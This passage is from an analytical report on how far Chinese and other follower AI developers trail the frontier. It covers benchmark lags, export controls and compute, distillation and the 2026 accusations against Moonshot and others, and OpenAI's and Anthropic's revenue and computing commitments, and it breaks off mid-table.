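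American developers also train towards benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes doing so mildly as standard practice at many companies, some of which buy data for the tests on which they are behind. It describes GLM-5.3's published scores as genuine, but the model as probably narrower than the best American ones. Training towards benchmarks therefore distorts the measured lag only to the extent that followers do more of it or that it raises their scores more.

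Release decisions also bias the comparison. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for months by the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and a ranking of public models leaves out those months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would bring Epoch's average to about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, so the size of the correction is less well supported than its direction.

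The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, the 2.7% refers to Arena ratings in March 2026: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model. A percentage of an Arena rating has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. The 39-point difference means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is close, but it measures preferences and isn't comparable with percentage points on a test.

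*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the gap was around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Stanford's figure from March was slightly lower, so the two presumably use different data or methods.

Some rankings measure usage rather than capability. Chinese models have often filled the top places on OpenRouter, but, as Heffernan notes, that list counts the tokens each model processes, and low prices and open weights bring in much of the traffic. A cheap model can therefore top the list while being many months behind the frontier.

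### Export controls and computing power

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. With fewer chips, companies do smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so they learn more slowly which ideas work. Chinese developers have partly got round the controls by smuggling American chips and renting them in other countries. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have talented researchers but that limited computing power holds them back. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has an interest in stricter controls, but independent figures also show a large difference in computing power.

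The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese competitors. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate counts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

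IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between computing power and capability. It estimates that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch observes. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps, so the 13-month estimate is firmer than the estimate for distillation.

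IFP's figures also give a rough estimate of the effect of stricter controls. A sixteen-fold American advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the expected lead. If the loss of rented chips doubled the advantage to 32-fold, the expected lead would rise from 13 months to about 16. If Chinese developers still made up half of that lead, their lag would rise from six and a half months to about eight. Ahmed reports that the United States has tightened its rules on rented chips and that the lag could reach nine months.

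Export controls aren't the only reason for the difference. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, which is about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese companies. Chinese companies would therefore probably have much less computing power even if they could buy any chip they wanted. But the controls may also have reduced their spending, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to each.

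In Heffernan's figures, investment was growing by about 76% a year at the American companies and by more than 80% at the Chinese ones. If the ratio of computing power between the two groups stays roughly constant, IFP's method predicts a constant lead. In Sytsma's equation, extra computing power acts like φ, the leader's steady advantage, and imitation acts like a negative λ. The lag settles where the two balance, so the lead persists without growing.

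### Two readings of a roughly constant lag

The various estimates do not show a clear trend:

| Comparison | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on the ECI | 7 months (average, 2023–2025) | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Open-weight models on the ECI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Open-weight models on British cyber tests | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (2026) |

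The gap in points has grown, however. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the ECI leader when it appeared in January 2025, while Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 were each about 6 points behind a year or so later. Some widening is expected when progress speeds up, even if followers stay the same number of months behind, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. Seven months of progress amounted to 3.5 points when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and amounts to about 8 points at 14 points a year.

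This counts against a self-reinforcing lead. Reasoning models more than doubled the frontier's rate of progress when they arrived in late 2024, and American companies had them first and had far more chips. If being ahead had made these companies progress faster than their followers, the lag in months should have grown, but the table shows no consistent growth. The evidence is weaker for the period since early 2026, when AI systems began to do more of the research, because the lag has had less time to respond.

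The same record also counts against the idea that followers can eventually catch up through imitation alone. Chinese developers have had more than three years to study American products, hire talented researchers and adopt published methods, yet they have never led the ECI. Imitation helps less as a follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. To take the lead, Chinese developers would need either more computing power or their own discoveries that American companies couldn't quickly copy.

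Neither reading is much evidence about any single company's lead. A country's lead is easier to keep than a company's, because the country stays ahead as long as any one of its developers is ahead.

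## Why have followers been able to catch up?

Every company that matched GPT-4 or o1 had to train its own model, because OpenAI kept the trained parameters of both to itself. AI may spread quickly because it is software, as Abiri argues, but these followers did not copy the leaders' software. They got only the news that something worked, some published methods, experienced staff and some of the leading models' answers. Most of them could also buy or rent equipment similar to the leaders'.

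### Knowing that a result is possible

Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that fail. Suppose a company has ten equally promising ideas, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. If the company tests them one at a time, it finds the right one after 11 months on average. If a competitor's announcement reveals which idea works, the company needs only two months. Its managers will also be more willing to commit a lot of computing power to that one idea.

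When a leader shows a result, its rivals learn that the idea behind it works. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had this effect, and DeepSeek matched its mathematics result within months. But a follower still needs the staff and chips to carry out the idea, and it can't learn this until the leader shows a result. No rival had a comparable model while OpenAI kept o1 secret.

### Published research

Followers can learn from a paper both that an advance has been made and how to reproduce it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it. Google did not lead the ECI until March 2025.

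Followers also publish their techniques. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that the company's core techniques and papers are public, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*. In March 2026, Moonshot published a technical report on one of these techniques, which changes how a model's layers pass information to one another. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 four months later, so American companies could have used the technique first. According to Moonshot, K3's structural changes together improved scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times over K2 (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*).

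If that figure means the same chips do 2.5 times as much work that contributes to capability, the gain is worth about four months at the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months per doubling of computing power. But Moonshot was comparing K3 with its own earlier model, and American companies were improving their methods too. K3 therefore narrowed the gap only to the extent that Moonshot improved faster than they did.

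Published methods generally don't narrow the gap either, because the leader can use them too. If the leader has ten times the follower's computing power and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective computing power. A follower gains on the leader only from papers that describe something the leader already does, and leaders now publish fewer of those.

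### Staff who change employer

Researchers also know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to tell early that a large training run is going wrong. Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than they protect this kind of knowledge. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered, voids most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

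Anthropic is the clearest case. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and three years later it overtook OpenAI for first place on the ECI.

Meta set out to hire experienced people in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had fallen far behind. It put Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, roughly halved Meta's gap to the ECI leader. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so the two effects are hard to separate.

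Meta has not narrowed the gap since. New employees know what their old company was doing when they left, but that knowledge becomes outdated. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises 7 points in the six months after they leave.

More general expertise spreads through universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing under Tang Jie, who later founded Zhipu. Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, which relays a CNN report, says that Yang then took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. An education like his lets a follower understand and use what others publish, though it doesn't include any company's secrets.

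### How a model learns from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer chooses questions in the area it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher and records the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code or checking a result against a known solution. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as the student learned earlier from web pages. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

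A teacher model can also grade the student's own answers, and the grades become rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek used Claude in this way too.

Distillation alone tends to bring the student close to the teacher and no further, because the student scores best in training by writing exactly what the teacher would have written, including the teacher's mistakes. Discarding wrong answers loosens this limit. If a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, four attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. A student that trains only on the correct answers may become more reliable than its teacher on similar problems. But if the teacher never solves a problem, the student has no correct answer to copy. To surpass the teacher on such problems, the student's developer needs something else, such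 as its own reinforcement learning or a larger base model.

A follower that distills a leader's model is learning from a finished model, and the leader is usually already working on a better one. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Switching to newer models can keep a follower's lag short, but the follower remains behind the leader.

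The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that distillation from American models had grown from academic experiments into mainstream industrial practice. It also noted that distillation preserves selected skills in cheaper models but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

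### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale without permission. It called distillation itself, which means training one model on another's answers, a widely used and legitimate method that frontier developers apply to their own models. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

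Anthropic's figures then grew quickly. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a June accusation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* cover a longer report from 10 September.

| Anthropic's report | Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
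|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | about 28 million |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million (May to July) |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12 million (14 days in July) |

Two days before the September report, the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically drawn on American frontier models since 2024.

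These counts come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check them. They also don't show how much the followers learned. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 selected examples for R1, and s1 needed 1,000, so Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would be more than enough to matter. But Anthropic could not see how many of them ended up in a training run.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before and said that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*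 (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that nobody had presented evidence.

Moonshot had answered the rumours on 21 July, when Huang said that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. He did not say that Moonshot had never trained on Claude's answers. CNN later reported that Moonshot had denied the accusations. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* notes that Beijing had called similar earlier claims groundless. In talks with American officials that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

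Fable is unlikely to have been the main source, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that this short gap led some experts to doubt the White House's account. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers for a final round of training, but probably too short to shape the base of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older Claude models could have contributed more. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and that the vast majority went to Opus models.

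K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude, but that text could have got there by accident through web pages, as DeepSeek says answers from OpenAI's models got into its own data.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, attacked Moonshot's decision to release K3's weights but said that distillation alone could not have produced such a model.

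Better evidence came in November, after American safeguards had improved. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Zhipu who said the safeguards had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another person said they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. These sources are anonymous, but losing access would not have slowed Moonshot if it had gained nothing from distillation. Moonshot therefore probably trained on American models' answers, though this is unlikely to account for most of K3's capability.

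### Chips, cloud services and capital

American followers can buy the same Nvidia chips as the leader or rent them from the same cloud companies, and Google also designs its own. Competitors also supply each other. For example, Anthropic has agreed to a computing partnership with SpaceX, which is run by Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic. Investors can fund a follower long before it earns much. Anthropic, for instance, pitched investors for $5 billion in 2023.

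Chinese companies have had to rely more on rented computing power. According to The Business Times, Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for overseas services of this kind above a threshold equal to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 at six-month intervals, but a person with knowledge of its operations said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all overseas access.

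Releasing models less often would lengthen Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last. Going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, adding about three months to its average lag.

Some Chinese developers are less exposed than others to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

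### How much depends on secret methods?

If computing power explains nearly all progress at the frontier, a leader with equally well-equipped rivals has little to gain from guarding its methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much of it does. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

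log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the training compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer effect captures whatever helps one company get more from the same compute across its models, and the remainder is specific to each model.

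Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result expresses it as extra compute. The period effect for the newest models is 0.69, so methods available to everyone had become about 7.5 times as efficient as in the first period. Developers differed by even more. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 61 times as efficiently.

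Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, after a correction for guessing:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
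| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole increase. The researchers attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it.

This is good evidence about why the frontier rose, but much weaker evidence about why one frontier company beats another. If OpenAI and Google train with similar amounts of compute, compute can't explain the difference between them. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient on compute falls to 0.47, and OpenAI's developer effect is 0.28 higher than Google's. That difference is equivalent to using about four times as much compute, and a secret method that produced it would be very valuable. But the standard error on OpenAI's effect alone is 0.35, so the true difference could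 easily be zero.

The estimates for the leading companies are no more precise in the full sample. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of a small developer, but the 95% interval runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times the small developer's efficiency. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore cannot show that these companies' secrets matter little.

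Its compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, mostly from one website. Without those models, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute still makes the largest contribution, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared methods. (The parts in that version add up to 1.2, not the total of 2.5 that the paper gives, so the check is less reassuring than it should be.)

The choice of models also makes compute look more important. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the computing power those models use while answering. They report that including them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. GPT-4.5, the best model in their data, never led the ECI, because o1 had already scored higher. So by early 2025 the study's frontier no longer matched the actual one, and the study had left out the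 clearest example of a secret method that produced a large jump.

The 61-fold advantage also needs careful interpretation, because it compares Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, not with OpenAI or Google, and appears mainly among smaller models. Some of it may reflect distillation, because the researchers count teacher models as part of a company's secret sauce. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 15% with a fiftieth of the compute an early Google model needed. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller version, and the compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

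The 7.5-fold gain in shared methods is more useful for explaining catch-up. It took about 20 months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. If a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's computing power and increases it fourfold each year, better methods and more chips together multiply its effective compute by about 14 a year. At that rate, it reaches the leader's present level in about 13 months. The Institute for Progress also estimates 13 months, though the exact match is partly luck, since the fourfold growth is an assumption. A follower can reach the leader's past level without ever having as many chips, but the leader will have improved further by then.

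### Do challengers try harder?

Catching up also takes effort, and the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a challenger has more incentive than the leader to make that effort. Suppose the leading company earns $10 billion a year from its model and a better model would earn $12 billion. The leader would gain only $2 billion a year by developing the better model, because it would lose the profits from the old one. A challenger that took the whole market would gain the full $12 billion.

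Jennifer Reinganum (1983) reached a similar result for large innovations when nobody knows how long the research will take. Josh Lerner (1997) found the same pattern among disk drive makers, where companies behind the leader tended to innovate more. Google's position before ChatGPT fits this argument, since a chatbot that gave direct answers threatened its income from search advertising, while OpenAI had no such income to lose.

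Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by considering what the leader loses if the challenger succeeds. Suppose that after the challenger succeeds, the two companies compete, and the old leader earns $4 billion while the challenger earns $5 billion. If the leader gets there first instead, it earns $12 billion, which is $8 billion more. The challenger gains only $5 billion from success, so the leader should be willing to spend more. This holds whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors together.

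However, their model assumes that whoever spends most is certain to get the innovation and that a patent then keeps the other company out. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well. OpenAI's head start in reasoning models kept competitors out for only months, and pre-empting a rival is worth much less when the lead is that short.

The threat of losing first place can still make a leader work harder, as OpenAI's reported "code red" after Gemini 3 Pro suggests. Arrow's argument helps explain why followers keep investing, but it doesn't imply that leaders will relax. The argument applies best to followers close behind, because a company with little chance of winning has less reason to keep spending.

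### Which channels can a leader close?

| Channel | What a leading company can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a result is possible | Keep the result secret | Any released model reveals it |
| Published research | Stop publishing its own | Papers from universities and rivals |
| Staff | Pay more and limit who knows what | People can still leave |
| Distillation | Detect and block it | Other companies' models |
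| Chips, cloud services and capital | Very little on its own | Almost everything, for domestic rivals |

Leaders have made the most visible progress against distillation, but Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models shows why one company cannot stop it alone. As long as one strong model is easy to query, a follower can distill from it, even if it is a slightly worse teacher.

Governments can restrict access to chips, but only for foreign followers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation affects some Chinese developers sooner because it affects post-training, the stage that refines a model between major releases. Limits on rented computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Together, these measures could lengthen the Chinese lag in 2027 without helping OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stay ahead of one another.

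A leader can mainly try to control what it reveals to its American rivals. It can publish less and guard its methods. But once it releases its best model, rivals can see what the model can do and learn from its answers, and withholding the model would mean giving up the revenue from selling it.

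## Has a lead in models turned into a lead in money and computing power?

A lead can also reinforce itself through sales, because the company with the best model could win the most customers and use their money and data to build a better one. Parts of this loop have worked since GPT-4, but it has not kept any company ahead. Customers have bought the model that suits their work, which is often not the top-ranked one. New computing power takes more than a year to arrive, and investors have given trailing companies money they had not yet earned from customers.

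### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is typically one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. At a fast-growing company, this figure is far higher than revenue for the calendar year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, while the annualized figure it was announcing was over $9 billion.

OpenAI began with a large revenue lead. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and Anthropic's at about $1 billion. *Race to a Trillion* (aicentral, 2026) reports that Anthropic was ahead by early April 2026. The table marks a figure "press" if it appeared in the press without a clear origin.

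| Date | OpenAI | Origin | Anthropic | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | press | about $1 billion | press |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | finance chief | $9 billion | press |
| Early April 2026 | $24 billion | press | $30 billion | press |
| May 2026 | – | – | $47 billion | press |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | unnamed sources | $65 billion | unnamed sources |
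| End of September 2026 | almost $50 billion | investor documents | $71 billion | company filing |
| End of October 2026 | – | – | $81 billion | company filing |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | press | – | – |

The May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's August figure from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* (2026). Anthropic's last two figures are the most reliable because they come from the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

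The companies also count revenue differently. When Amazon or Google sells Claude through its cloud service, Anthropic counts the full price. OpenAI counts only its own share of what partners such as Microsoft sell. According to 董 (2026), *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, investors tried to convert the figures to a common basis but concluded that they lacked the information to do so.

Calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that partners' fees and marketing together took about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which limits how much this accounting overstates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. Deducting the full 19% lowers Anthropic's April figure from $30 billion to about $24 billion, level with OpenAI's, so the accounting could explain its entire lead that month. The same deduction lowers Anthropic's actual second-quarter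 revenue from $11.5 billion to $9.3 billion, still above the $6.7 billion that Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* gives for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore passed OpenAI during the second quarter of 2026, even when its revenue is counted roughly the way OpenAI counts its own.

OpenAI had not regained first place in revenue by the latest figures. In late September, Axios was the first to report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $70 billion, almost level with Anthropic's. Axios then corrected the figure to $50 billion in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), OpenAI had told investors that revenue was up 70%, and the higher figure came from adding this to the $40 billion reported in August.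 But the 70% covered growth since the start of July. Mint, citing the Financial Times, attributes the error mainly to an attempt to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still at about $50 billion at the end of November.

Anthropic's revenue lead was not compounding by then either. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, while OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The gap widened from $4.8 billion to $7 billion, but Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters.

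The earlier reversal is stronger evidence against the loop. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had more than five times Anthropic's revenue, far more users and the top model on the ECI. About a year and a half later, it had lost its revenue lead.

### Do customers follow the best model?

OpenAI led the ECI continuously from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, and Anthropic overtook it in revenue during that period. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* attributes this mainly to Anthropic's coding tools. Claude had ranked first on a leading software-repair test in November 2025, and businesses bought it for programming. Citing data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, Aicentral reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 46% to 35%.

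In the third quarter, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140% to 47%, even though Claude Fable 5 led the ECI for most of that time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to the models' practical quality, since customers disliked several of the cheaper Opus models and Fable had problems with data retention. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Mint adds that some users objected to Fable 5's safeguards, and that companies moved simpler tasks to cheap Chinese open-weight models.

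OpenAI's own sales stopped growing after September. *OpenAI第四季度营收增长不及内部目标 GPT-6.2发布表现平淡拖累销售* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, lists the weak reception of GPT-6.2 as one of the main reasons.

Better models do bring in customers, if "better" means better at the customer's own tasks for the price. But customers who arrive within months for a better model can leave just as fast for the next one, so they are a poor basis for a lasting lead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) says that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend roughly $900, which seems to suggest that customers stay. The increase shows that they use far more AI, but many of them may have increased their spending on other companies' models too.

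### Why ChatGPT kept growing

Among consumers, by contrast, changes in the lead had no visible effect on ChatGPT's user totals. OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in November 2025. The figure was 900 million by the following spring and 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Over that year OpenAI twice lost first place on the ECI and twice regained it.

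Habit is probably the main reason consumers stay with ChatGPT. Any leading model can answer most everyday questions, so someone who already has ChatGPT on their phone gains little by comparing it with its rivals. Saved conversations and settings also make switching slightly harder. A business that uses a model through a programming interface can often try another by changing a few lines of code, and its large bill gives it a reason to look for a cheaper one.

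Distribution can also work against OpenAI. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, and Mint reports that Gemini had 650 million monthly users in November 2025. This monthly figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, but it shows how quickly a company with existing products can reach a large audience.

OpenAI's lead among consumers has lasted, but it hasn't funded a lead in models. Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about 8% of its weekly users, and the rest use computing power without paying for a subscription. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Free users account for only part of that difference, since OpenAI also spends heavily on research and on products such as robots and chips.

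### Does usage data improve the next model?

Conversations with users could help a developer by showing which answers people prefer and by supplying realistic tasks for training. Developers publish little about how much either helps, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

ChatGPT's many conversations with users have not been enough to keep OpenAI ahead. Anthropic took first place on the ECI with far fewer users, and DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on problems that a program could grade, which requires no users. Since 2023, OpenAI has also told business customers that it does not train on their data unless they agree, which excludes some of the most valuable material from training.

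Data from programming work could still help a company keep its lead. Anthropic can learn from Claude Code, its programming tool, which changes programmers accept and whether the code then runs. This may have helped Anthropic stay strong in coding, but it was already strong there before the tool became popular, so it is unclear from the record whether the data is a cause of that strength or a result of it.

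Customers can also keep the benefit of their usage data for themselves. Pinterest trained open-weight models on its own data and cut the cost of some tasks by more than 92% compared with closed models, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). This is evidence that usage data is valuable, but Pinterest didn't need a frontier developer to make use of it.

Some of the leader's sales help its followers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. These customers probably include other developers that train on Claude's answers. At that rate, about $2 billion of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year would have come from customers breaking its terms.

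### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic's revenue has only recently begun to cover its computing bill. In the first half of 2025 the bill was 201% of revenue. A year later it was 55%, or $8.95 billion. At least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, rather than on serving customers. Sales can therefore now pay for the next model, as a self-reinforcing lead requires.

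Converting sales into computing power is slow, however. Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of computing to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In the spring of 2026, demand for Claude Code exceeded that capacity, and customers faced frequent outages. The median model has led the ECI for only seven weeks, so a lead in models usually ends long before the chips bought with the resulting revenue are running. A company therefore needs a commercial advantage that outlasts its technical lead to turn sales into computing power.

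That capacity's effect on profits can also reverse. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter but $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Those figures imply that its computing costs rose from about $5.5 billion to nearly $10 billion in one quarter, much faster than its sales.

Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI but at first planned to spend less on computing. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's planned spending at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Anthropic's filing later listed $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. The totals may not cover the same kinds of contract, but Anthropic could now be ahead in planned computing as well.

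Much of the equipment belongs to other companies. The five large technology companies in the Goldman Sachs projections were expected to invest about $764 billion in 2026, more than ten times the $70.7 billion that Anthropic had to pay under its commitments in the twelve months from September. Thezvi and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) list its main suppliers, several of which compete with it or own part of it:

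| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Makes the competing Grok models |
| Google | $111 billion | Makes the competing Gemini models, owns 13.7% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Owns 14.7% of Anthropic |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | – |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic |

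Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the clearest case of a company using commercial success to get computing power. SpaceXAI has fallen behind in models and now rents capacity to Anthropic in its large data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. Three months at that rate would come to almost as much as Anthropic's whole computing bill for the third quarter. But renting gives Anthropic less control than owning would. Inter Capital notes that an earlier version of the contract let either side leave with 90 days' notice.

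### How investors helped a follower catch up

Outside money is the main reason that OpenAI's early revenue did not give it a decisive advantage in computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and earned only $4.6 billion. Investors covered the difference and much more:

| Date | Money for Anthropic | Valuation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
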